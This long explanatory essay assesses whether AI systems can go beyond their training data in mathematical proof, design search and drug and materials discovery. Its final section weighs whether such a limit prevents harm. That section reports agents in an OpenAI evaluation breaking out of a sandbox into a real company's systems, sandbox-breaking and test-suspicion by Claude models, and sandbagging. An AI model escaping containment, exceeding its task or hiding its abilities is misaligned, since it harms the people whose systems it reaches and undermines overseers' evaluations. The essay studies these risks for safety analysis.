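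Existing methods helped OpenAI's model most in its October result on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem is to show, first, that the theory is mathematically consistent without approximations and, second, that it predicts no massless particles. The model dealt only with the first part. As Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains, it built on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks that ten people like Balaban would have finished the first part by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the second part and guesses that a solution is far off.

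That contrast fits the premise that learned systems work best near their data, but "near" can include work that specialists had left unfinished for decades. The model's written proof is 1,147 pages long.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeroes of the zeta function lie on one line, apart from some that mathematicians understand well. The zeroes determine how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. Alpöge released a proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two programs had confirmed that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers had accepted every step.

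unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the proof also covers a more general version, for a family of similar functions. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years.

By Alpöge's account in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps that he has not yet mastered. The result therefore can't show what Claude would have done alone. A person may also have reached the same result without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that mathematicians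 are still checking a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had shared it with colleagues months earlier.

In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. If that expectation is right for the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge's code contains an idea that goes far beyond anything in the training data. But the code is so long and untidy that nobody can yet tell whether it contains a new kind of mathematics or a huge arrangement of known steps. Alpöge expects that most of the code will turn out to be unnecessary.

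### How often the models fail

Companies announce their successes, so a list of discoveries can't show how reliable a model is. In a 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". He also noted that outsiders seldom learn what the attempts cost, how much people helped, or how much of a solution was already in the literature.

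In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to measure the success rate fairly. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, picked the most difficult and interesting ones still open in August 2026. Models had to prove or disprove the resulting 68 conjectures in Lean, without human help. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

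Further attempts with Astra, some with bigger budgets, brought the total to five. One of the additional results concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two are one example, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest member is smaller. Erdős asked in 1931 whether the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works, however small.

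Astra settled one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. It settled none of 56 others in 172 completed attempts. So its success depended much more on the problem than on luck in a particular run. Three of the five results were proofs rather than counterexamples, which weakens the reassurance that Gowers took from the unit distance case.

The 3% rate probably understates what the models can do with open problems in general. Bloom deliberately chose hard problems, and the list could not include any that AI had already solved, such as the unit distance problem. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to express it in Lean. Failed attempts don't waste anyone's time, though, because Lean rejects every wrong proof. A mathematician who asks for an ordinary written proof has to find the mistakes, and Wood warns that it will often be easier for models to produce a convincing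 proof than a correct one.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests models on an easier kind of problem. Its organisers collect questions from their own research that they have already answered with short, unpublished proofs. In the second round, four AI systems tried ten problems, and expert referees judged the answers without knowing who wrote them. Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system.

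The best entrant was ProofCouncil, in which one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof, another criticises it, and other models can offer advice. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) report in *ProofCouncil* that the system solved six problems, with at most minor corrections, at about $350 each. A single query to GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12 and solved four of the nine problems on which the two could be compared. On one problem, the critic accepted a proof that the referees later rejected because it relied on a claim that none of the cited papers supported.

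Schmitt and colleagues also asked mathematicians for open questions from their own work, and reviewers have assessed 21 of the answers. Five were complete solutions and two more looked promising. Eight made useful progress, four made none, and two solved an easier problem than the one intended.

| Problems | Attempted or reviewed | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős, Astra within the budget | 68 | 2 |
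| FrontierMath Erdős, Astra over all attempts | 68 | 5 |
| Open questions from researchers, ProofCouncil | 21 | 5 |
| First Proof, second round, any of four systems | 10 | 7 |

The numbers are less clear for OpenAI's mass release in October. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. Even if all 722 manuscripts are correct and each settles a different problem, the model left most of the problems unsolved. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results in the release, but mathematicians will need a long time to decide how many matter.

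Results can be new even if the system that found them rarely succeeds, but a low success rate limits how much they count against the claim that learned systems cannot reliably produce new results. A model that solves 3% of hard problems is reliable in a useful sense if a proof checker shows the user which solutions to trust. Without the checker, the user would have little reason to trust any particular answer.

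### Science is slower to check

Few sciences have anything like Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, a group of proteins that carry out chemical reactions in cells. The New York Times reported a different account from a research group in Copenhagen, which said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

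A laboratory test of the enzymes can't settle this dispute over who contributed what. Claude may have done little more than develop the main idea if the group's findings already contained it, but if they contained only puzzling measurements, explaining them could be a real discovery. Deciding between the two would require comparing the group's dated notes with a full record of what Claude received and wrote. Mathematicians face the same difficulty when they ask whether a proof was already in the literature, but they can search published papers.

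Kirgis and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, so the agents could not have learned the answers. The agents did all the engineering for both projects, but the original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

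Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may be strict with a rival version of their own paper. Still, they know best what a good answer would look like. The failure also resembles ProofCouncil's two misread problems. A computer can confirm that code runs or that each step of a proof follows, but someone has to judge whether the work answers the right question.

### Choosing what to prove

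Tao's remark about the Riemann hypothesis implies that a solution can leave much of the work undone. If people value a hard problem for the concepts they must build to solve it, a proof that nobody understands gives them the answer without most of the benefit. Maynard said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. People had to do this kind of work even on the unit distance proof, which was short and clear by comparison. Sawin saw that one prime was enough where the model had used many. He also examined whether the method could extend to distinct distances or to unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles to both.

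Mathematical research also involves choosing questions, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test does not measure this. Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. In all the mathematical cases above, people had posed the main problem, often decades earlier, and in the Riemann case a person had also chosen the approach.

But a model that writes a long proof has to pose many smaller questions. Litt says that in his research, finding the statement of a crucial lemma (an intermediate result) is often much harder than proving it. The unit distance model found the lemmas it needed, and at one point in its reasoning it wrote that "number fields deserve a closer look". Gowers expects that AI will soon also reach a high level at formulating definitions, building theories and asking interesting questions. No one has yet tested models on those abilities the way Adamczewski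 and Bloom tested them on solving problems, which would be hard because mathematicians often need years to recognise a good question.

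## Can AI design things better than any it has seen?

A proof checker can test a mathematical idea without anyone building anything, but to test an idea for a drug, a chemist has to make the molecule and try it on bacteria and later on animals, which is slow and expensive. Design is also hard for learning systems because designers usually want something that scores higher than every known example.

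To save money, designers often replace most physical tests with a surrogate model, a learned predictor of how good a design would be. A computer can then search through millions of designs in the time one experiment takes. This works only if the surrogate's predictions are accurate for the designs the search picks, but the search tends to pick designs whose quality the surrogate overestimates.

### How a search finds the surrogate's mistakes

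Let x be a design, such as a list of a wing's dimensions, and f(x) its true quality. The designer wants the x with the highest f(x), but knows f only for past designs x₁, x₂ and so on, with measured scores y₁, y₂ and so on. The usual method first trains a surrogate f̂ to make the sum of (f̂(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² as small as possible. It then looks for the x with the highest f̂(x), for example by repeating the step

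new x = old x + η ∇f̂(old x),

where the gradient ∇f̂ points in the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. If the designer can't run new tests along the way, researchers call the problem offline optimisation.

Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true value of 0, and the surrogate's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The predictions are correct on average, but the search picks the candidate with the highest prediction, which is typically about 3.2, and that candidate's true value is still 0. Searching a million candidates raises the highest prediction to about 4.9 without making the design any better. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler that *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) cites.

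The search still helps if the designs differ in true quality. When the true values vary as much as the surrogate's errors do, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has a predicted value of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3, which is far better than a random pick.

The problem is worse because errors usually grow with distance from the data. Suppose 2,000 designs all have a true value of 0, and the typical prediction error is 0.5 for the 1,000 near the data and 2 for the 1,000 far from it. The highest predicted value is about 1.6 among the near designs and about 6.5 among the far ones, so the search almost always ends far from the data. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) add in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* that valid designs often make up only a small part of the space, so the search may end at something nobody could build.

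The errors can also be abrupt. *K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026) divided a radio circuit's layout into small squares, each either metal or empty. Adding one metal square to a layout substantially changed how signals passed through the circuit. A network that predicts similar behavior for similar layouts will tend to miss such jumps.

### Staying close to the data

Trabucco and colleagues trained the surrogate to give low scores to the designs that would otherwise fool it. During training, a program starts from known designs and climbs 50 steps in the direction of higher predicted scores. The training then lowers the surrogate's scores at the points the program reaches and raises them at the known designs. In full, it minimises

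½ × average of (f̂(x) − y)² over the data + α × (average f̂ at the points reached − average f̂ over the data),

where α sets the degree of caution. Under certain assumptions, and with α large enough, the researchers proved that the surrogate does not on average overestimate the designs that such a climb finds.

They compared the method with others on seven benchmark tasks and report that only theirs beat the best known design on every task. One task was to find a good body shape for a simulated four-legged robot. The best shape in the data scored 0.565, and a search with an ordinary surrogate ended at 0.293, worse than copying that shape. Another task was to find an eight-letter DNA sequence that binds strongly to a certain protein. The best example scored 0.439, the cautious method reached 0.945, and the ordinary surrogate reached 0.977.

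The DNA result shows that a learned surrogate can lead to designs far better than any in its data, sometimes without special caution. But there are only 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences of eight letters, so even the best one can't differ much from the rest. The benchmark's scoring was also generous, because each method proposed 128 designs and the researchers counted only the one with the best true score. Finding that one requires testing all 128. On three of the seven tasks, the "true" score came from another learned model.

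Caution can also rule out good designs. In the earlier example of near and far designs, subtracting four times the typical error from each prediction brings the best-looking far design down to about −1.5 and the best-looking near one to about −0.4. The search then prefers the near design, as intended. But a far design that is truly worth 5 would score about −3, so it would usually lose to the near one too. Trabucco and colleagues note that if α is too large, the search can't leave the data.

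Later methods try to reduce this drawback. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) describes surrogates that learn to rank designs, and generative models that produce designs directly from a desired score. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) uses a diffusion model as the surrogate, with extra training to keep its average predictions and its rankings accurate. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) addresses cases with few past designs to learn from. None of these methods can supply measurements from untested regions, so they still depend on an inductive bias that suits the problem.

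### When is a material unfamiliar?

Designers need more caution when a design is really far from the training data, but intuition is a poor guide to which designs are. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 tests that look like extrapolation. Each test removed a whole group of materials from the training data, such as every compound of magnesium or every crystal with a certain symmetry. The models then predicted the formation energy of the missing materials, which helps to show whether a material is stable.

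Most of the tests were easy. When the researchers left out one element at a time from a large database, their best network had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements. A much simpler method based on decision trees did so for 68%. These models describe an element by properties such as its row and column in the periodic table, so an element left out of the training data still resembles some that were included. A language model that treated each element's name as an arbitrary token did well on ordinary tests but was the worst on most of the tests with a left-out element.

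Li and colleagues then looked at how densely the training materials surrounded each test material, as the models represent them. When magnesium compounds were left out of training, 76% of them still lay in well-covered regions, compared with only 13% of oxygen compounds when those were left out. Predictions for the remaining oxygen compounds were almost useless.

More data of the same kind did not help with the unfamiliar materials. In the largest database, the error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold as the training set, which contained no hydrogen, grew from 10,000 materials to a million. This supports the premise that scale doesn't remove the limit, at least when it doesn't add variety. It agrees with the experiments on small language models, where more parameters did not make up for missing kinds of examples.

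One test concerned GNoME, Google DeepMind's system for finding new crystals. Its developers trained it on materials with up to four elements and presented its success on materials with five or more as an ability that emerges with scale. Li and colleagues found that 92% of the test materials with five or more elements lay within the region the training data covered. Their network's error also fell steadily as they added data, with no sudden drop.

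As with the image classifiers, whether a material falls inside the region depends on how the model represents its inputs, and a material inside it can still be new. The finding therefore undermines the claim that GNoME was unusually good at extrapolating, but it doesn't show that its crystals were unoriginal.

Other critics questioned the crystals themselves. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined Google's results in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and, as quoted by Silicon Republic, found "scant evidence" for compounds that "fulfil the trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility". They also objected that "materials" was too broad a word for a list of only inorganic crystals. Google DeepMind said it stood by all the claims in its paper. 404 Media's *Google Says It Discovered Millions of New Materials With AI* reports that two outside groups had published analyses suggesting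 the research was oversold.

This dispute is partly about what should count as new. A crystal can be missing from every database and still be a known compound with one metal swapped for a similar one. Predicting that a crystal is stable doesn't show that it is useful, or even that anyone can make it.

### Designs that people have made and tested

Laboratory tests of learned designs give firmer evidence.

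| Design | Made and tested | Worked | Distance from known examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics from SyntheMol-RL | 79 | 13 | 7 of the 13 passed filters for structural novelty |
| Antibiotics from Krishnan and colleagues | 24 | 7 | The two leading compounds had new core structures |
| Antimicrobial peptides | 3 | 3 | About 35% identical to known sequences |
| Radio amplifiers | 2 | 2 | Irregular metal patterns in place of standard parts |

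*SyntheMol-RL* describes a system that assembles molecules from chemical building blocks, choosing among 46 billion compounds that chemists could easily make. Reinforcement learning steers it towards molecules with high predicted activity against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and high predicted solubility in water. One of its compounds, synthecin, also worked in mice with wounds infected by MRSA, a strain of the bacterium that resists many antibiotics.

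Krishnan and colleagues gave their system more freedom. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Integrated Proteome-Wide Target Prioritization for Drug Discovery against Multidrug-Resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, they screened more than 45 million chemical fragments and generated over 36 million candidate molecules. Seven compounds were active, and two of them reduced infections in mice. These results show antibacterial activity, but few drugs that work in mice become medicines.

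Peptides are short chains of amino acids, the units that make up proteins. *Combating Antibacterial Resistance* describes a generative network that produced 104 new peptides. A second network predicted that 26 of them would be highly active. The researchers tested three, and all three worked. The most potent also reduced the number of bacteria in mice. The peptides' low similarity to known ones is impressive only because they worked, since a random chain would also be unlike known peptides. With just three tests, the true success rate is very uncertain. A method that works 40% of the time would succeed three times in a row about 6% of the time.

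The drug studies chose their compounds from millions or billions of candidates, so the optimizer's curse should apply to them. SyntheMol-RL's 16% success rate is what one might expect if the surrogate's predictions were informative but too optimistic. To measure how much the surrogate contributed, researchers would also have to make and test some randomly chosen compounds from the same 46 billion.

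A design can work without being better than earlier ones, and the radio amplifiers allow a direct comparison. Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026), in *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier With Pixelated Output Combiner*, designed the metal pattern that joins the outputs of two transistors. Their grid of 15 × 15 squares allows 2²²⁵ patterns, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷. They simulated 77,000 random patterns, which took 129 hours, and trained a network to predict the electrical behaviour of other patterns. A search that imitates evolution then combined and altered patterns, scoring up to 4,000 of them in each of up to 240 rounds.

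Zhou and colleagues built two of the resulting amplifiers on circuit boards. These turned 74% and 76% of the electrical power into radio signal at full power, and 55% and 51% at about an eighth of full power. Among the published amplifiers they were compared with, both rank near the top at full power. At the lower power level, a 2022 design was more efficient, at about 64%, though it worked at a lower radio frequency. The new patterns thus perform about as well as good human designs, though they look nothing like a conventional circuit.

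### What carries a design beyond the data

In the radio case, Zhou and colleagues used circuit theory and transistor data to calculate how the metal pattern should behave before the network made any predictions. The search therefore had to match a fixed target instead of pursuing an ever higher score. They also checked both patterns in a full simulation before building them. The network mainly made the search faster, since it could score thousands of patterns within a second, while simulating 960,000 at the team's rate would have taken about 67 days.

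A project at the University of Southern California suggests that physics simulation can produce new chip designs without a learned model. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026), the university's own account, describes how Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi design radio chips. Their program starts from a simple shape, such as a spiral, and adds or removes a square of metal at random. It runs a full simulation after every change and keeps only the changes that help. Chenna estimates that generating enough data to train a network for these chips would take several decades.

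A commercial factory has made the chips, which look a bit like QR codes. According to the university, one amplifier performs better than any made with conventional approaches. Neither researcher can explain why the shapes work. The article doesn't say how many designs failed, but the project shows that a long enough search, using a simulator that stays accurate for unfamiliar shapes, can produce a strange and effective design without a learned model.

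Saha and colleagues combine the two approaches. A diffusion model produces a group of layouts, and a simulator calculates how each one behaves. The program then corrects each layout by

new layout = old layout + ρK(y − z),

where y is the desired behaviour, z is the simulated behaviour and ρ sets the strength of the correction. K is an estimate, from differences within the group, of which changes to a layout go with which changes in behaviour. If each extra 1% of metal goes with a rise of 2 units, for example, a layout that falls 4 units short gets about 2% more metal. This brought the layouts closer to the desired behaviour in the researchers' experiments. The learned model supplies plausible starting points, and the simulator corrects its errors in places where the training data are a poor guide.

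Nobody has a comparable simulator for whether a molecule will kill bacteria in a living animal, so the antibiotics are the best evidence here that a learned model can itself generalize beyond its training examples. Seven of SyntheMol-RL's compounds were potent and structurally unlike known antibiotics. Unless such compounds are surprisingly common, the model must have learned something about antibacterial activity that holds for unfamiliar structures. However, the building blocks were not new, and the model was wrong about most of the compounds the chemists made.

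Repeated testing can help a model design further beyond its original training data. Helix (2026) describes researchers who add the crystals they succeed in making to the database used to train their models. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory automates much of this work. AI chooses the materials and recipes, and a robot arm mixes and heats the ingredients. Failed attempts also help because they show where the surrogate's predictions were too optimistic.

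How far a designer can safely go from the data depends partly on how many designs they can test. If each compound has SyntheMol-RL's 16% chance of success, independently of the others, a laboratory that makes ten has about an 83% chance that at least one works. Someone who can build only one design and has no trustworthy simulator has to accept the 16% chance or choose a design closer to known ones.

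## Would an inability to extrapolate keep AI from causing great harm?

If AI systems could never go far beyond known designs, they would be less useful to engineers. Some people would find that limit reassuring, because such systems also couldn't invent a weapon that nobody is prepared for.

### The case for protection

Societies have defences against many of the dangers they know. Doctors stockpile treatments for known diseases, banks watch for known kinds of fraud, and constitutions divide power because people remember how earlier rulers seized it. An AI system that could only repeat known methods would keep running into these defences. To take control from governments, for example, it would probably need a plan that the defenders had not foreseen, and critics say a learned system can't reliably produce one. This inability would also have an advantage over a rule or a filter, because no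 user can talk a model into doing something it can't do.

A language model that could only do the sorts of things people do could still cause great harm. Language models learn first from human writing, so they might be limited in this way. A related argument is that such a model should find it as hard to take over the whole world as people do, since no person or group has done it. But people have carried out coups, wars and genocide. A model could also run as many copies, and ten thousand copies that were competent at forgery could do much more damage than one.

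Thane Ruthenis (2023) clearly made the protective argument in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and alignment means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend.) He called language models "basically safe" and thought developers could make them a thousand times larger, with the same kind of training, without getting one that plots against people. He thought the models could not secretly search for actions that would bring about some outcome in the world, and that the properties that made them safe would also keep them from inventing new fields of science. He still expected people to misuse them for things like cheap mass surveillance.

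Ruthenis meant this as a warning. If the same limit makes AI systems both safer and less useful, developers who remove it to make the systems more useful will also remove the safety it provided. He imagines a researcher who correctly concludes that current models are safe, later changes the design to fix a weakness, and forgets that the earlier conclusion depended on that weakness.

His assurance covered the training methods of 2023. Developers have since added far more reinforcement learning, and the resulting models have found proofs that mathematicians accept as new. None of those proofs started a new field, so his prediction about science has not clearly failed. But applying his assurance to today's models requires a new argument. A reviewer of Ruthenis's essay doubted the assurance even for the older methods. Much human writing records the decisions of people pursuing goals, and the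 reviewer thought a system trained to predict it might come to pursue goals itself.

### Drexler's bounded services

The engineer Eric Drexler reached a reassuring conclusion by a different argument. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future with many AI services, each of which performs a task for people, such as translating a text or designing a machine. Together they could do everything one might want from a superhuman mind, including developing new services, without any single agent that pursues its own aims. His example of a safe service is a translation system, which could draw on very broad knowledge of the world and become better than any human translator, but whose job would still be to translate.

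Drexler's picture relies on the limits people put on each system's task and resources, and on people guiding and checking the work. He includes planning and design among the services, and a service could design a bridge unlike any other without having any aim beyond that bridge. His argument would therefore still hold if learned systems turned out to extrapolate very well.

It has a different weakness, which is that somebody has to keep the tasks bounded and also choose harmless ones, since designing a weapon can be a bounded task. Drexler says AI services would bring "ample risks", including giving bad actors more power and making it easier to build the dangerous agents his approach is meant to avoid.

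### Novelty in the companies' safety rules

AI companies already use the difference between known and new dangers to decide how much protection a model needs. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels in each of three fields: High, for capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and Critical, for those that create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

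| Company and field | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | CB-1: could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon | CB-2: could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High: could help a novice to create a known threat | Critical: could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could produce a regulated or new one with no human help |
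| OpenAI, cybersecurity | High: removes bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Critical: could attack many well-defended critical systems through unknown flaws without human help, or could devise and carry out new strategies from a general goal |
| OpenAI, AI research | High: as useful as giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant | Critical: could fully automate AI research |

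At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, and under the 2025 framework it must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that a new version of the framework was on the way.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic had held its judgment about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

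Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again decided that it fell short of CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the reasons from its system card. Teams of specialists had used the model on demanding research scenarios, and most participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without it. But no report from any model so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant, and Anthropic called it "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" for overestimating how new a small variation on existing work was.

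That finding is the best evidence for the protective argument because it matches Ord's claim that generative models are poor at distinguishing good unfamiliar outputs from bad ones. Having to sort through a model's bad ideas reduces the time experts save, and a novice could not sort through them at all.

But neither company's upper threshold measures novelty alone. OpenAI's Critical level in biology includes producing a known, regulated threat without human help. Anthropic's CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace experts, and a model with some new ideas might still fail to do so because it makes careless mistakes. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of company policies, CB-2 used to be about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists from start to finish.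 Anthropic describes the change as a clarification.

In cybersecurity, the word "novel" has at least two meanings. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. With suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote that it saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, although the model matched or beat Anthropic's earlier models on every cyber test in its system card.

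The two models differ, and they are also judged by different standards. A familiar type of programming mistake, in a place where nobody has looked, is new to the software's owner and to the company that protects it, but not to computer science. Finding it takes what Boden calls exploration of a known space, which learned systems already do well and which is usually all an intruder needs.

### When known methods are enough

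Most of the worst things people have done to each other required no invention. Even when a method is known, many people may lack the skill to use it, and its victims may have no defence. OpenAI likewise holds that a model at its lower level, High, could contribute to severe harm by making existing dangers worse. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

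A model can seriously help experts, not only amateurs, without reaching the threshold for new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached that threshold, CB-2, but thought that without its safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such actors may supply the new idea themselves and use the model for the laborious parts. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons.

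Known methods can also achieve more when used quickly and at scale, since hundreds of attempts may succeed where one would probably fail. A person might need years to make that many attempts, while a company's computers could run them in parallel overnight. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic had its models look for 1,829 software flaws that others had already found and published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them. Since the flaws were public, the training data may have described some of them. But an unnamed security firm also told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

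Known steps can also add up to a new result. In 2003, physicists abandoned a calculation about black holes because it was too laborious. Anthropic says a sister version of the same model has now completed it.

Making many attempts helps an attacker most when each one is quick and easy to check. A program can test almost immediately whether a way into a computer works, and if the attacker has a copy of the software, nobody else will notice the failures. A plan to seize power can't be tested this way, because it depends on how officials, soldiers and voters would react, and a failed attempt would alert everyone. Inventing a new biological weapon falls in between, because laboratory tests are slow and need materials and premises that governments can watch. So if present systems do rely on quick checking to get beyond their training data, that limit protects people much less from attacks on software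 than from an unforeseen political plot.

In July 2026, during an evaluation, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. The break-in shows that agents can cause harm their developers did not foresee, and it made little difference to Hugging Face whether the method was new to experts. The break-in alone does not show whether the agents invented a new technique or could have, because a series of familiar steps is often enough to get into a system that has a weak point.

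The incident does count against relying on an assumed inability. OpenAI had isolated the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them from reaching the outside world. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use that involves tools. Drexler's services face the same difficulty, since the agents had a bounded task and went outside its limits.

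### Later systems may not share the limit

Even if present models cannot do truly new things, that may not last. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it had until then been confident its models were safe to release because of the "models' own limitations". It said that even without safeguards, its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. It expected this to change soon, and less than 17 months later it placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, up from High for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

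OpenAI relied on those limitations while also working to overcome them. Ruthenis had warned about this, although OpenAI did notice the change and wrote new rules. A developer could easily miss such a change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists as one limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. A model's abilities also depend partly on the search, tools and checking programs around it, so somebody else could remove a limit after release without changing the model.

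AI systems may also shorten the time people have to prepare, by speeding up AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its research scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of development over a sustained period. Two months later METR, which tests frontier models, estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, according to Mowshowitz. The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic announced that it had reached its threshold for faster AI research, based on what it expected from future models.

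This does not prove that later systems will invent new kinds of weapon. Faster research might run into an obstacle that engineering can't remove, and a critic in 2018 or 2023 could have named many abilities that language models still lack. But a government planning for the next ten years can't base its plans on the failures of this year's models.

### How firmly can a test establish an inability?

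A model that fails a task 20 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 14%, since at that rate 20 straight failures would happen about one time in twenty. Another 20 attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A tester who wants to rule out a rare but disastrous ability would need far more attempts, and expert teams can't repeat a two-day exercise thousands of times.

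More attempts do not help if the test limits the model, as the standard harness seems to have limited Astra on the ARC games. Something similar may have happened to Mythos 5.2 in the exercise, where the teams reported serious practical problems. Anthropic noted that these problems involved particular products and the use of tools, and did not necessarily reflect the model's ability. A determined group with months to spare might fix such problems.

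In its outside review of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR criticises Anthropic for relying on tests that need a lot of human work to reach its verdict on new weapons. The latest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers could find appeared in May 2026, with an earlier model. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but asks what result would have led to a different one. He describes a series of small improvements that each look unimportant compared with the previous model, and doubts that the current method would show when the danger becomes real.

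A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI uses the term sandbagging for a model hiding what it can do. Its rule is that when a model might be doing this, testers should either find a way to bring out its full ability or assume a cautious upper limit.

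Companies can also choose what to do when the evidence is unclear. In August 2026, before deciding that Astra met the Critical threshold, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model did. Under that standard, a model counts as dangerous until there is good evidence that it isn't. If a company instead waits for positive signs of a dangerous ability, weak tests will make its models look safer. The argument that an inability to extrapolate would prevent great harm needs evidence that meets the stricter standard, and Anthropic has expressed uncertainty about new chemical and biological weapons.

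### What the protection would cost

Most of the abilities that make a model dangerous in biology also make it useful there. OpenAI's examples include reasoning about biological data, predicting chemical reactions and guiding laboratory experiments, all of which can lead to a medicine or help someone recreate a threat. Systems that could not go beyond known methods in biology could not invent a new weapon, but they would also be of little use in inventing a defence against one.

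Safeguards can be more selective than an inability to extrapolate, which would hold back safety researchers as much as attackers. Anthropic blocks most biology research requests to Fable 5.2 and passes them to an older model, while approved scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser restrictions. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computation. Both measures are expensive, and determined users may get around them, but they keep the underlying abilities available to people with good intentions.

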